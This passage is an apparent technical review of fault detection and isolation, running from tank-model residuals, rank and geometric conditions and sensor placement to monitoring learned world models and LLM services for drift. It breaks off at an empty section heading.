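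A frozen reference causes fewer false alarms when the monitor chooses its own inputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) used prompts for which several next tokens were about equally likely, so that a small change to the model would change which was most likely. It sampled 53 model services 50 times per prompt as a reference, then took three samples a day for 23 days. Eight services changed persistently. Because the prompts stayed the same, a shift in what users were asking could not cause an alarm.

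A baseline can also move at some times and freeze at others. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a fast and a slow average of the squared residuals. The slow average serves as the baseline and updates only while the fast one stays close to it. On a data stream with a steady drift, this kept the baseline at its pre-drift level. But the baseline freezes only after the two averages have separated, so in the example above, a similar rule with a margin wider than 0.1 would never freeze it.

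### When a change in the data is a fault

Machine learning researchers call this problem concept drift. They distinguish a change in a model's inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. If the tank usually runs near its target and an operator begins to hold it at a deviation of 10, the inputs have changed, but an accurate model stays accurate as long as the coefficient is still 0.9. If the coefficient has become 0.95, the relation has changed and the model is wrong at every level except the target. A change in inputs alone can still make a learned model's predictions worse, because the model may never have fitted well in the new range.

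*Fault Detection and Monitoring using a Data-Driven Information-Based Strategy* (Ramírez, Silva and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal link between concept drift and fault detection. It considers outputs that are a function of the input plus independent noise. The residual is just that noise when the model has the right function, but it generally depends on the input once the function has changed. The detector therefore estimates the mutual information between input and residual, which is zero only when they are independent. The paper proves that, with enough data, the detector almost surely settles on the right decision. The detector needs no examples of faults, and the paper also tests it on simulated aircraft engines.

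Suppose the tank's coefficient is now 0.95 but the model still uses 0.9. The residual is then 0.5 at a deviation of 10 and −0.5 at a deviation of −10. If the level spends equal time on both sides, the residual averages zero and a CUSUM for a change in the mean won't detect the fault. A dependence test can, because the residual varies with the level. A constant pump fault adds 0.5 at every level, which shifts the mean, so the CUSUM can detect it. The residual stays independent of the level, so a dependence test would miss this fault. The mutual information test also needs a model that was right to begin with, whereas a learned model's errors usually depend on the input from the start.

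It's often unclear what the residual should be for a language model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes scoring each interaction, for example on calibration or agreement with user feedback, and running a change detector on the scores. Xie points out that the drift may come from the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves or its tools, so the problem is broader than classical concept drift. The paper reports no experiment.

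Someone still has to choose the score, and a poor choice can miss the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns the score instead. At each step, the monitor uses past data to pick a function that should be larger after the suspected change. It then bets that the function's value on the next observation will exceed its average on a fixed calibration set. Without a change, these bets make no profit on average, whichever function the monitor picks, so a large accumulated profit is evidence of a change. The false-alarm guarantee is proved for large calibration sets, though 30 examples were enough in the experiments. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones. The method avoids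 the recalibration problem because the calibration set stays fixed while the monitor learns the score.

An alarm rule can still flag changes that do no harm. *WATCH* (2025) addresses this for models that output a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method reweights its calibration data to resemble the new inputs. If the sets then contain the right answer at the chosen rate without becoming too wide to be useful, it treats the shift as benign. A benign shift may look harmful at first, because the method needs some data to estimate the weights.

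Tests that look only for a change in the data can raise false alarms when the shift does not hurt accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect harmful shifts without new labels, in networks that make predictions for tables of data. Its method briefly retrains the network's last stage to contradict the network's original predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small labelled set. These two aims conflict on familiar data. If the network can meet both easily, the new data probably lie outside its competence, and the method raises an alarm. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on benign ones. The theorem behind it covers only extreme shifts, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. No method that uses only inputs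 can detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs themselves stay the same.

True labels reveal such a change, but they are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few of them to correct a larger number of labels produced by another model. The monitor raises an alarm only when the deployed model's average error has demonstrably risen more than a set tolerance above its original level. The paper proves a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the quality of the machine-made labels, and tests the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

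However, the average includes every step since the first day of deployment, so it responds slowly to drift that starts late. If the error rate is steady for 10,000 steps and then rises by 0.1, the average takes another 10,000 steps to rise by 0.05.

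## When can a fault be detected, and when can it be told from other faults?

CUSUM and the other alarm rules can detect a fault only if it shifts the residual. Some faults never do, because normal disturbances could have the same effect on the sensors, and changing the threshold or waiting longer will not make these faults detectable. Other faults shift the residual in the same way as a different fault would, so the engineer gets an alarm but can't tell which fault to repair. For linear plants, theorems give the exact conditions under which each problem occurs, and an engineer can check them from the plant model before collecting any data.

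### The rank conditions

The conditions compare the paths by which each unknown reaches the sensors. Let z stand for a shift of one step forward, so that zx(k) means x(k+1). The tank's equation becomes (z − 0.9)x = u + d, and the sensor reads

y1 = (u + d)/(z − 0.9) + s.

The pump fault d reaches the sensor through the factor 1/(z − 0.9), which spreads it over time, while the bias s reaches it through the factor 1. With several sensors, each unknown has a column of such factors, one per sensor. In his guide, Varga collects the columns of the disturbances in a matrix G_d and those of the faults in a matrix G_f. (The d in G_d stands for disturbance and has nothing to do with the pump fault.) Fault j, with column G_fj, is detectable exactly when

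rank[G_d G_fj] > rank G_d.

The rank is the number of independent columns, and a column is independent if no filtered combination of the others reproduces it. To be detectable, the fault must therefore move the sensors in a way that the disturbances could not, however they varied over time.

In a tank without disturbances, rank G_d is zero and the pump fault and sensor bias both have nonzero columns, so one sensor is enough to detect either. If the neighbours draw unknown amounts of water, the draw reaches the sensor through −1/(z − 0.9) and rank G_d becomes 1, the most that a single sensor allows. No fault is then detectable, because some pattern of draws would explain any reading. A second level sensor makes a bias in either sensor detectable again, but the pump fault stays undetectable with any number of level sensors because its column is the draw's column with the sign reversed.

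*Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that all faults are typically detectable if there are more measurements than disturbances. The pump and the draw are an exception because they enter the tank at the same place.

To identify every fault even when several occur at once, the plant must satisfy

rank[G_d G_f] = rank G_d + m_f,

where m_f is the number of faults. Each fault must add an independent column, so there must be at least as many sensors as independent disturbances and faults together. The tank with one sensor and two possible faults fails this test.

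A sensor fault and a pump fault can produce identical readings. If the tank is at its target when the sensor acquires a bias of 1, the sensor reads 1 from then on. If the pump instead delivers 1 too much for one step and 0.1 too much in every later step, the level really rises to 1 and stays there, so the sensor gives the same readings. No method could tell the two cases apart from these data. An engineer who knew that pump faults are always constant could rule out the second, but the theory allows each fault to vary over time in any way.

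Even that knowledge may not be enough to tell faults apart when they drift slowly. A bias that grows by 0.01 per step produces the same readings as a pump fault that starts at 0.01 and grows by 0.001 per step, and either could be ordinary wear.

### The geometric condition

*Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky, 1986) gives a geometric version of these conditions. It treats the plant's hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per state variable, and each fault as a push in a known direction. To get a residual that responds to fault 1 but not to fault 2, the designer must make the filter insensitive to the direction of fault 2. The filter must usually be insensitive to other directions as well, because the plant's dynamics carry the push into them.

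An unobservability subspace is a set of directions that some filter can ignore completely. Let S be the smallest such set that contains the direction of fault 2, and let L1 be the direction of fault 1. A suitable residual exists exactly when

S ∩ L1 = 0,

which means that the direction of fault 1 lies outside S. If it lies inside, every filter that ignores fault 2 ignores fault 1 too. With more than two faults, S must contain the directions of all the faults that the residual should ignore.

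Their worked example has three hidden states, with sensors on the second and third. Fault 2 acts on the first two states, and these two make up S. Fault 1, written m1, acts directly on the third state, whose rate of change is

2x2 + 5x3 + 0.5(u1 + m1).

The sensors measure x2 and x3, and the command u1 is known, so fault 1 is the only unknown in this equation. A filter based on the equation responds to fault 1 and never to fault 2. If fault 1 had acted only on the first state, which has no sensor, no filter could have separated it from fault 2.

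The method covers stuck, dead and biased pumps because only the direction in which a fault moves the state matters. It also covers changes in the plant. If the tank's coefficient goes from 0.9 to 0.95, the level gains an extra 0.05x(k) at each step, as it would with a pump fault of d(k) = 0.05x(k). In the theory, a changed tank and a faulty pump are therefore the same fault, and adding level sensors will not separate them. Testing whether the residual depends on the level can separate them, but only if we assume that a pump fault does not depend on the level.

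*Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems* (Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel, 2020) reduces a stricter version of the problem, in which one observer must separate all the faults, to a short calculation. For each fault, the engineer writes the first effect it has on the sensors as a column. The observer can separate the faults exactly when the columns are linearly independent. If two pumps feed a tank with two level sensors, a fault in either pump first appears as an equal rise in both readings. The two columns are then the same, so the observer cannot separate the two faults.

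These results assume an exact model. Massoumnia and colleagues call their filter "finely tuned" and warn that changes in the plant's parameters can upset it. Seiler, Bokor and colleagues, in *Robust Model Matching for Geometric Fault Detection Filters*, measured the effect of model error on a simulated plant with two actuator faults. With the exact model, each residual responded to its own fault with a gain of about 1 and hardly at all to the other fault. When two of the plant's parameters were wrong by up to 10 per cent, the response deviated from the intended one by about a third of that gain in the worst case. They calculated that no other filter could have done much better.

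### Two sensors on the tank

Give the tank a second level sensor, which can develop a bias of its own:

y2(k) = x(k) + s2(k).

One residual compares the two sensors, and another compares the second sensor with the model:

r1(k) = y1(k) − y2(k) = s(k) − s2(k),

r2(k+1) = y2(k+1) − 0.9y2(k) − u(k) = d(k) + s2(k+1) − 0.9s2(k).

A fault signature shows which residuals a fault changes, with 1 for a change and 0 for no change. A bias in sensor 1 has the signature (1, 0), a pump fault has (0, 1), and a bias in sensor 2 has (1, 1). The three signatures differ, so the engineer can identify any fault that occurs alone. Varga calls this weak isolation. Strong isolation also works for simultaneous faults.

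If sensor 1 and the pump fail together, both residuals change, giving the pattern (1, 1), which wrongly indicates a fault in sensor 2. The rank condition rules out a complete solution, because the tank has three possible faults and only two sensors. Adding sensors does not change this, because each new sensor can also develop a bias. A tank with n level sensors always has n + 1 possible faults.

A third residual helps a little. It is the two-reading residual of the first sensor:

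r3(k+1) = d(k) + s(k+1) − 0.9s(k).

It adds no information, since r1 and r2 determine it, but it makes the signatures more distinct.

| Constant fault | r1 | r2 | r3 | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 bias of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0.1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| Pump fault of 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Sensor 2 bias of 1 | −1 | 1, then 0.1 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |

Each fault now leaves exactly one residual unchanged. Massoumnia and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that single faults can be isolated whenever each pair of faults can be separated. If sensor 1 and the pump fail together, all three residuals change unless their effects cancel in r3. No single fault changes all three, so the engineer learns that at least two components have failed, but not which ones.

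The third residual also reduces the harm from thresholds. Suppose a residual must exceed 0.2 to count as changed. After the first step, a bias of 1 in sensor 2 leaves r2 at 0.1. With r1 and r2 alone, the pattern is then (1, 0), so the engineer replaces sensor 1, which is working. Massoumnia and colleagues describe this risk for schemes that use as few residuals as possible. With all three residuals, the pattern is (1, 0, 0), which matches no fault in the table, so the engineer at least knows to investigate further.

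### Faults that leave only a brief trace

A residual of 0.1 is small, but it lasts as long as the bias does. In some plants, however, the residual returns to zero while a constant fault is still present. Varga therefore defines a stricter property, strong detectability. A constant fault is strongly detectable if some stable filter gives a residual that stays away from zero for as long as the fault lasts. The definition also covers other persistent faults, such as steady oscillations.

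To see it fail, change the tank's coefficient from 0.9 to 1. This describes a tank that drains at a fixed rate whatever its level, so a deviation stays as it is until the pump corrects it. With one sensor, the two-reading residual becomes

r(k+1) = d(k) + s(k+1) − s(k).

A constant pump fault still gives a constant residual, but a constant sensor bias of 1 gives a residual of 1 for one step and zero afterwards. The bias passes the rank test for detectability because it changes the residual, but a monitor that misses that one step will never detect it.

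An observer only makes the residual last longer. With a gain of 0.4, the residual falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, and continues towards zero. A gain of zero would keep it at 1, but an error in the starting estimate would also last forever and look exactly like a sensor bias, so the definition requires a stable filter. The underlying problem lies in the physical tank, which behaves the same way at every level, so its behaviour gives no evidence that the true level differs from the reading.

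The same result follows algebraically, because a bias reaches the two-reading residual through the factor z − a, where a is the tank's coefficient. A time shift leaves a constant signal unchanged, so z can be set to 1 for a constant bias. The factor is then 0.1 for a = 0.9 and zero for a = 1.

If the bias drifts upward by 0.01 per step, the residual in this tank stays at 0.01 however large the bias becomes. In the original tank, the residual grows with the bias.

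Adding a second sensor restores a lasting signal, because r1 stays at 1 or −1 after a bias in either sensor. But r2 and r3 return to zero, so after the first step both biases have the signature (1, 0, 0). The engineer can see that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong. Varga defines a separate signature table for persistent faults, which differs from the ordinary one in this tank. A monitor that has to find old faults needs this table.

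### Structural analysis and where to put sensors

Structural analysis requires only a list of which variables appear in which equations, whereas the conditions so far require a complete model with parameter values. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) recommends structural analysis for early design work, when nobody knows the parameter values yet.

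For the tank with two sensors, the list is short:

- e1, the tank equation, contains the unknown x and the fault d.
- e2, the first sensor, contains x and s.
- e3, the second sensor, contains x and s2.

The level at successive steps counts as a single unknown, and commands and readings are known. To build a residual, the engineer uses one equation per unknown to eliminate the unknowns, and one more to check the result. With one unknown, any two equations are enough. Equations e2 and e3 give r1, e1 and e3 give r2, and e1 and e2 give r3. Each residual can respond only to the faults in its own equations, so the whole signature table follows from the list alone.

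*MSO Sets and MTES for Dummies* (Glotin, Travé-Massuyès and Chanthery, 2024) explains how algorithms do this for larger models. They first find the overdetermined part, which has more equations than unknowns, then search it for minimal sets with exactly one more equation than unknowns. Many of these sets are unnecessary for diagnosis. One example with six equations, three unknowns and three faults contains eight minimal sets, but some of them respond to the same faults, and three combinations of faults are enough for the best possible isolation.

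Krysander and Frisk (2008), in *Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis*, use a similar check for isolation. To test whether fault i can be told from fault j, they delete the equation that contains fault j. If the equation with fault i is still in the overdetermined part, some residual responds to i but not to j. With one sensor on the tank, deleting e1 leaves a single equation with one unknown, so the sensor can't be checked against anything. With two sensors, e2 and e3 remain and can be checked against each other.

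The same test shows where another sensor would help. Krysander and Frisk's example is a plant with five linked state variables, four possible faults and no sensors, so no fault is detectable. A sensor on the fourth variable, x4, makes one residual possible. This residual responds to faults 3 and 4, which influence x4, but not to faults 1 and 2, which act on x3. A sensor on x1 or x2 makes all four faults detectable, because every fault eventually influences these variables.

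The engineer must add two sensors to separate the faults as far as possible, and five different pairs work. No pair separates faults 1 and 2, which enter the same equation. If the new sensors can also fail and the engineer wants to isolate their faults too, she needs at least three. In some solutions, two of the new sensors measure the same variable.

Krysander and Frisk point out that these results hold only in the best case. The tank has the same structure whether its coefficient is 0.9 or 1, so structural analysis cannot show that a constant bias vanishes from the residual for only one of these values. Jia and colleagues instead give a condition that guarantees faults can be isolated in every plant with a given pattern of zero and nonzero coefficients. The condition is conservative, so faults can also be isolated in some plants that fail it.

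Engineers already use structural analysis to design learned residuals. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three connected tanks, which has 12 equations, 10 unknowns and six faults. They choose equation sets that together separate the faults as well as possible. Each set determines the layout of a neural network, which learns the functions from data. However, the guaranteed separation applies to the equations, which the networks only approximate.

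### What takes the place of the equations

A network that detects pedestrians in camera images has no list of equations to analyse, and a monitor has no formula for the correct output to subtract from the actual one. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) therefore uses a set of reliability tests instead of comparing the output with a fault-free one. The tests check for signs of trouble, for example in scenes where a camera has too little visual information to track its own motion.

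*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) develops this idea into a theory for self-driving cars. Its tests often compare two parts of the system that should agree. Suppose a car detects obstacles with a laser scanner (lidar) and a camera, and a fusion module combines the results. One test compares the lidar's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's obstacles with the fused ones. If both tests fail, five combinations of faulty modules could be responsible. If only one module is faulty, it must be the camera detector, because no other module is involved in both tests. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) also gives an example in which the tests identify a faulty module only if no other module is faulty.

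The pattern of passed and failed tests serves as a fault signature. Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the tests always identify the faults correctly whenever there are at most κ. They prove that a system is κ-diagnosable exactly when no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same test results. The theorem is about the tests and holds whether or not the modules are learned. They also tried the method in a simulator on Baidu's Apollo Auto, a full driving system. Some of their monitors identified faults more accurately than common baselines, and in realistic scenarios they raised the alarm early enough to stop the car before an accident.

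However, a comparison test is weaker than an equation. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two image classifiers trained on similar data, where the test passes if both assign the same wrong label. In the tank, r1 likewise stays at zero when both sensors have the same bias.

Comparisons can also test language models that grade other models' work. If two judges disagree about which tasks a model completed correctly, they cannot both be entirely right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to calculate which accuracies are possible for the judges, given how often they agree and disagree. The method raises an alarm if the judges cannot all meet a required standard. It needs no answer key, and its alarms are never false, provided that each task has a correct answer.

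*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies the method to two graders' labels for 25 comparisons of language model outputs, with three possible labels for each comparison. The disagreements alone prove that the graders cannot both have been right more than about 46 per cent of the time on every label. The paper notes that the method, like a smoke alarm, cannot identify the cause of a problem, and that it can never detect graders who agree on a wrong answer. These are also the limitations of r1, which shows that one of two sensors is wrong but not which one, and does not respond to an error they share.

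### An open-ended list of faults

A signature table also requires a list of possible faults. Massoumnia and colleagues allow a fault to vary over time in any way, but they assume the engineer knows where it enters. This is reasonable for a pump or a sensor. In a neural network, a fault may lie in any of the weights, and a change in the network's input data can alter many outputs at once, in combinations that nobody has listed.

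A fault missing from the list can have the same signature as one on it. For example, if a change in temperature gives both of the tank's level sensors the same bias, r1 stays at zero while r2 and r3 respond, which matches the signature of a pump fault in the table.

Antonante and colleagues reply that the designer can always add an "unknown failure mode" to a module's list. This works if the unknown fault stays within one module, because the tests can still locate that module. It fails if the fault could change every measurement independently. Such a fault needs one column per measurement in the rank condition, and these columns already reach the highest possible rank, so no other fault can be told from it.

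An open-ended list of possible faults harms isolation much more than detection. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on finding faults in engines, describes a residual as an anomaly classifier that models fault-free data. Such a residual can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated, as long as the fault disturbs the relation that the residual checks.

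If two faults can produce the same data, no method, including a neural network, can tell them apart from those data alone. Having too few measurements for the number of unknowns is therefore a warning for any system, although the exact count is a theorem only for linear plants. Having enough measurements does not guarantee that a learned system can tell faults apart, because its residuals may respond to faults they should ignore.

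The measurements must also be independent. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a range check cannot find the fault. Methods that compare a gauge with its neighbours worked well when the blocked gauges were scattered, but less well when a large cluster was blocked at once, as might happen in a dust storm.

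A robot with a learned world model and one camera has one stream of prediction errors but at least three possible causes of a lasting error: the arm, the camera and the model. A second camera can reveal that one of the cameras has moved, but it cannot distinguish a faulty arm from a faulty model, because in both cases the two cameras would show the arm in the same place, away from where the model predicted. Distinguishing them requires a measurement that changes when the arm is faulty but not when only the model is wrong. Joint encoders are the obvious candidate, but in Li and colleagues' experiment they did not register the offset that made the arm miss its targets.

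## Can residuals show that a learned world model no longer fits the world?

The simplest monitor for a world model raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between a prediction and the observation that follows, is too large. In experiments, such alarms caught many abrupt faults. They are less reliable for slow drift, and they do not identify what has changed. Other methods test whether the residual has the form that a particular fault would produce.

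### An alarm on prediction error

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tried the simple alarm with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that trains a world model and a controller together. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running to predict the next 16 steps. Their monitor later averaged the absolute differences between these predictions and what happened.

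In one simulation, while a robot arm held a ball at a target, researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow to imitate an actuator defect. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, which was easy to see because the arm had been nearly still. But earlier in the same run, while the healthy arm was fetching the ball, the error had peaked at about 1.5. A fixed threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm during the fetching would therefore have missed the defect.

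The error also rose when a simulated walking figure fell after a 50 per cent increase in gravity, and when someone hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. Some other changes were lost in the noise of the average error but were often still visible in individual variables. The elbow defect appeared most clearly in the elbow's rotation speed, whereas changes to the whole environment often caused small errors in many variables, so the pattern of errors could serve as a rough fault signature. The paper shows single runs and gives no detection or false alarm rates.

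Residuals can score well in tests where the faults are large and artificial. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared 700 normal stretches of movement with 5,250 synthetically altered ones in PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Plain prediction error separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.982, better than two more elaborate scores, which reached 0.957 and 0.972.

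In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) recorded a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre while a technician controlled it from more than 7,000 miles away. The usual failure was a dropped cable. The researchers trained a world model on normal runs only and tested both its prediction error and the spread it assigned to its own predictions, which measures its uncertainty, as alarm signals. For each signal, they took the highest smoothed value in each run and set the threshold so that about 85 per cent of normal calibration runs stayed below it.

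The uncertainty signal classified 92.0 per cent of the test runs correctly, compared with 87.9 per cent for prediction error. A competing learned method with roughly 20 times as many trainable parameters reached 89.3 per cent. These figures are averages over 32 ways of dividing the normal runs between calibration and testing. Each test used only seven normal runs and nine failures, so misclassifying one more run lowers a test's accuracy by about six percentage points, which is more than the difference between any two of the methods.

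Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better because a prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. But uncertainty is not a residual, because it does not use the outcome. If a slipped joint moved the arm to a familiar but wrong position, the uncertainty could stay low while the prediction error rose. The threshold also keeps its false alarm rate only if later normal runs resemble the calibration runs. Wear, sensor drift and changing conditions make them differ, so the rate may change over a long deployment.

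### When the change is gradual

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied slow sensor drift on four simulated walking robots. A small neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount per step for the remaining 700 steps.

The alarms almost never responded to drift below a certain rate, but almost always responded to drift slightly above it. For one robot, this boundary was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the alarm rule. Drift at those rates adds up to an error of between 0.2 and 2.8 by the end of the run. A slower drift would reach the same size later, so the boundary depends partly on the length of the test. Larger networks predicted better but did not detect slower drift than smaller ones did. Hong explains that the main alarm rule measures errors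 relative to their normal variation, which shrank as the predictions improved.

None of the alarm rules detected an error that oscillated around zero, but this does not establish Hong's conclusion that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible to such monitors. Hong argues that the positive and negative parts of the drift cancel, but they cannot cancel in the squared prediction error, which the monitors used. The oscillating error was also much smaller than the growing one. At a setting of 0.01, it never exceeded 0.01, while the growing error reached 7 after 700 steps. Even the largest oscillation, with an amplitude of 0.5, changed by at most about 0.03 per step. If the network mostly carries an error in one reading over to its next prediction, the residual shows only these small changes, as in the tank with a coefficient of 1.

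An alarm can also come too late. When the readings of a one-legged robot drifted by 0.05 per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was already unstable and fell in about half the runs even when there was almost no drift. Hong also tried the CUSUM rule, which raised false alarms in more than 95 per cent of cases without drift. The rule assumes that the statistical behaviour of residuals stays the same over time when there is no fault, but the learned model's errors did not meet this condition.

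### A mismatch has several possible causes

The main objection to prediction-error alarms is that, even when they work, a large residual does not show whether the model, the world, a sensor or an actuator has changed, as in the tank example. Domberg and Schildbach make this point about their own method and add that the error does not show whether the deviation matters. For example, the average error for their quadcopter combined a lasting error in vertical speed, because the real vehicle climbed more slowly than the simulated one, with a brief error caused by the broomstick.

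The causes require different responses. If the floor has become slippery, the model needs new data. If a camera has shifted, new data from it would teach the model the wrong relation. If a joint has slipped, the arm needs repair. Wang and colleagues note that deliberate manipulation can also cause deviations, and that attributing a deviation to its source requires telling these causes apart.

No alarm rule can identify the cause of an error from its size alone. But a world model's residual is usually a long list of numbers, and different faults may change these numbers in different ways.

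### Testing for one kind of fault

Li and colleagues use this extra information in a method called ACTUS, short for Action Uncertainty Self-correction. It considers only faults in which a robot distorts its commands, for instance by rotating them or executing them too weakly. The method keeps the world model frozen. For each possible distortion, it calculates what the model would have predicted for the distorted command and compares this prediction with the observation.

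In the tank example, suppose the pump delivers a fraction 1 + δ of every command, so a healthy pump has δ = 0. If δ is −0.2, a command of −2 leaves a residual of 0.4 and a command of 2 leaves a residual of −0.4. These residuals average to zero. But the prediction changes by the command, u, for each unit of δ, so the method multiplies each residual by its command. Both products are −0.8. Dividing their total, −1.6, by the sum of the squared commands, 8, gives −0.2, the correct size of the fault. A constant pump fault of 0.4 would give products of −0.8 and 0.8, which cancel.

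For a world model, the same calculation is

s = J′Σ⁻¹r.

Here r is the difference between the observed and the predicted code. Each column of J shows how one type of small distortion would change the prediction, and J′ is the transpose of J. Σ describes the size and correlation of the model's errors in normal operation, so Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to anything the model usually predicts badly. The score s has one entry per type of distortion. For movement in a plane there are four types: rotation, overall strength, unequal strength along the two axes, and shear. For movement in space, the method uses six: a change of strength along each axis and a rotation about each axis. The method computes J by differentiating the frozen network, so it needs no further training.

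### Why a weaker actuator can reduce the total error

The usual alternative is the total error, a chi-square sum over every entry of the residual, which a small fault barely changes. Suppose the code has 200 entries and the monitor examines 20 transitions. In normal operation the sum averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of about 89, so a fault that adds 10 moves it by 0.11 standard deviations. The score with four types of distortion captures the same 10 units in a sum over only four directions. That sum has a standard deviation of only 2.8, so the fault moves it by 3.5 standard deviations.

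The total can also fall, because a weaker actuator moves the robot less, which reduces the model's own error. If a small loss of strength reduced the variance of the model's errors by 5 per cent, the total in this example would fall by 200, far more than the 10 that the fault adds.

A fault can also cancel an existing error in the model. If the tank's model wrongly assumes that the pump delivers only 90 per cent of each command, a healthy pump leaves a residual of 0.1u, which disappears when the pump loses 10 per cent of its strength. In the formula that Li and colleagues derive for the expected total, only one term grows with every fault. It is proportional to the square of the fault, so it is tiny for small faults. ACTUS corrects for the existing error by using normal runs to estimate the distortion the model already implies, then measuring later shifts from that estimate.

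### The detection law

How easily the score reveals a shift depends on a single number,

λ = n‖δ‖²/κ,

where n is the number of transitions and ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift, measured by how far it moves the predictions relative to the model's normal errors. The factor κ is at least 1. It corrects for errors that persist from one transition to the next, which make n transitions less informative than n independent ones. With four types of distortion, a λ of 3.6 gives an AUC of 0.75. Detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many transitions, as with CUSUM.

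The law is a theorem about small shifts and long windows. It assumes that the model's normal errors average zero in the directions the score uses, and that calibration has measured their spread correctly. Li and colleagues tested the law with 254 shifts in three simulated tasks: PushT, moving between two rooms, and handling a cube with a robot arm. With windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUC was always within 0.05 of the value from the law. An engineer could therefore use normal runs to work out which shifts the monitor will detect.

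For the weakest shifts, the total error had an AUC of only 0.44 to 0.60. An AUC of 0.44 means the faulty robot had the larger error less often than the healthy one. The score outperformed the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except when the shifts were so strong that every method detected them.

### From detection to correction

The score also gives an estimate of the shift. After an alarm, ACTUS plans again and applies the inverse distortion to each command, so that the robot carries out the intended movement. The table shows the success rates in the two simulated tasks where shifts caused substantial losses.

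| Condition | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.873 | 0.520 |
| Shift, no correction | 0.650 | 0.378 |
| Shift, corrected by ACTUS | 0.862 | 0.432 |
| True shift supplied after the first block of actions | 0.864 | 0.440 |
| True shift supplied from the start | 0.854 | 0.467 |

On PushT, the correction recovers nearly all the lost success. On Cube it recovers much less, but a planner that is given the true shift after the first block does hardly any better, so poor estimates of the shift are not the main reason. Part of the loss comes from the delay before correction starts, and part comes from the limits on commands, since a planner can't compensate for a weak motor that is already at its maximum.

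These results pool 50 episodes with the same shift, as if 50 robots shared one fault. In a separate test on Cube, a single robot achieved 86 per cent of the possible gain within 16 episodes. When an actuator on PushT gradually changed strength, a version of ACTUS that gave more weight to recent data recovered 26.6 percentage points of success, compared with 12.0 for a version that weighted all past data equally.

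On the real arm, the encoders did not detect a 10-degree offset in the base joint, which ACTUS estimated at 10.1 degrees from wrist-camera images. Correcting for the offset reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The remaining error is about the same as when the healthy arm repeats the same movement.

ACTUS distinguishes faults in the arm from errors in the model by assuming that the model's errors are still those measured in normal operation. It therefore attributes any lasting change in the directions its score uses to the actuator. ACTUS would also diagnose a shifted camera or a changed environment as an actuator fault if either moved the observations in those directions, and its correction could then make the problem worse.

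### A limit that more robots do not remove

Part of a world model's error can stay constant throughout a recording session but change in the next, perhaps because of the lighting or the temperature of the motors. Within one session, such an error looks like a small actuator shift. Li and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect a shift smaller than this variation between sessions, no matter how many robots it pools data from within the session.

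Suppose the apparent strength of the motors varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and all the robots in a session share the same deviation. Averaging over 1,000 robots removes their individual noise and leaves a precise estimate of the sum of the fault and the session's deviation. If that sum is 1 per cent, we can't tell from the data how much of it is a fault. Under the detection law, λ can't exceed (shift / 2 per cent)². A shift of 2 per cent therefore has a λ of at most 1, which gives an AUC of about 0.64 for a single type of distortion.

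Normal data from the same session contain the same deviation, so subtracting them removes it. The researchers did this on the real arm. But someone has to know that the arm was healthy when it recorded the reference data, because if the offset was already present, the subtraction removes it too. Recording a new reference for every session would also hide drift that grows between sessions, much as a moving baseline does.

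ACTUS is also limited to a known family of faults. It can describe a rotated or weakened movement, but not a slippery floor, a failing camera or arbitrary drift in the model. If a large error remains after fitting the best distortion, the method raises a separate flag. This flag does not identify the cause, and it has the same weaknesses as a total error.

### When the true fault is missing from the list

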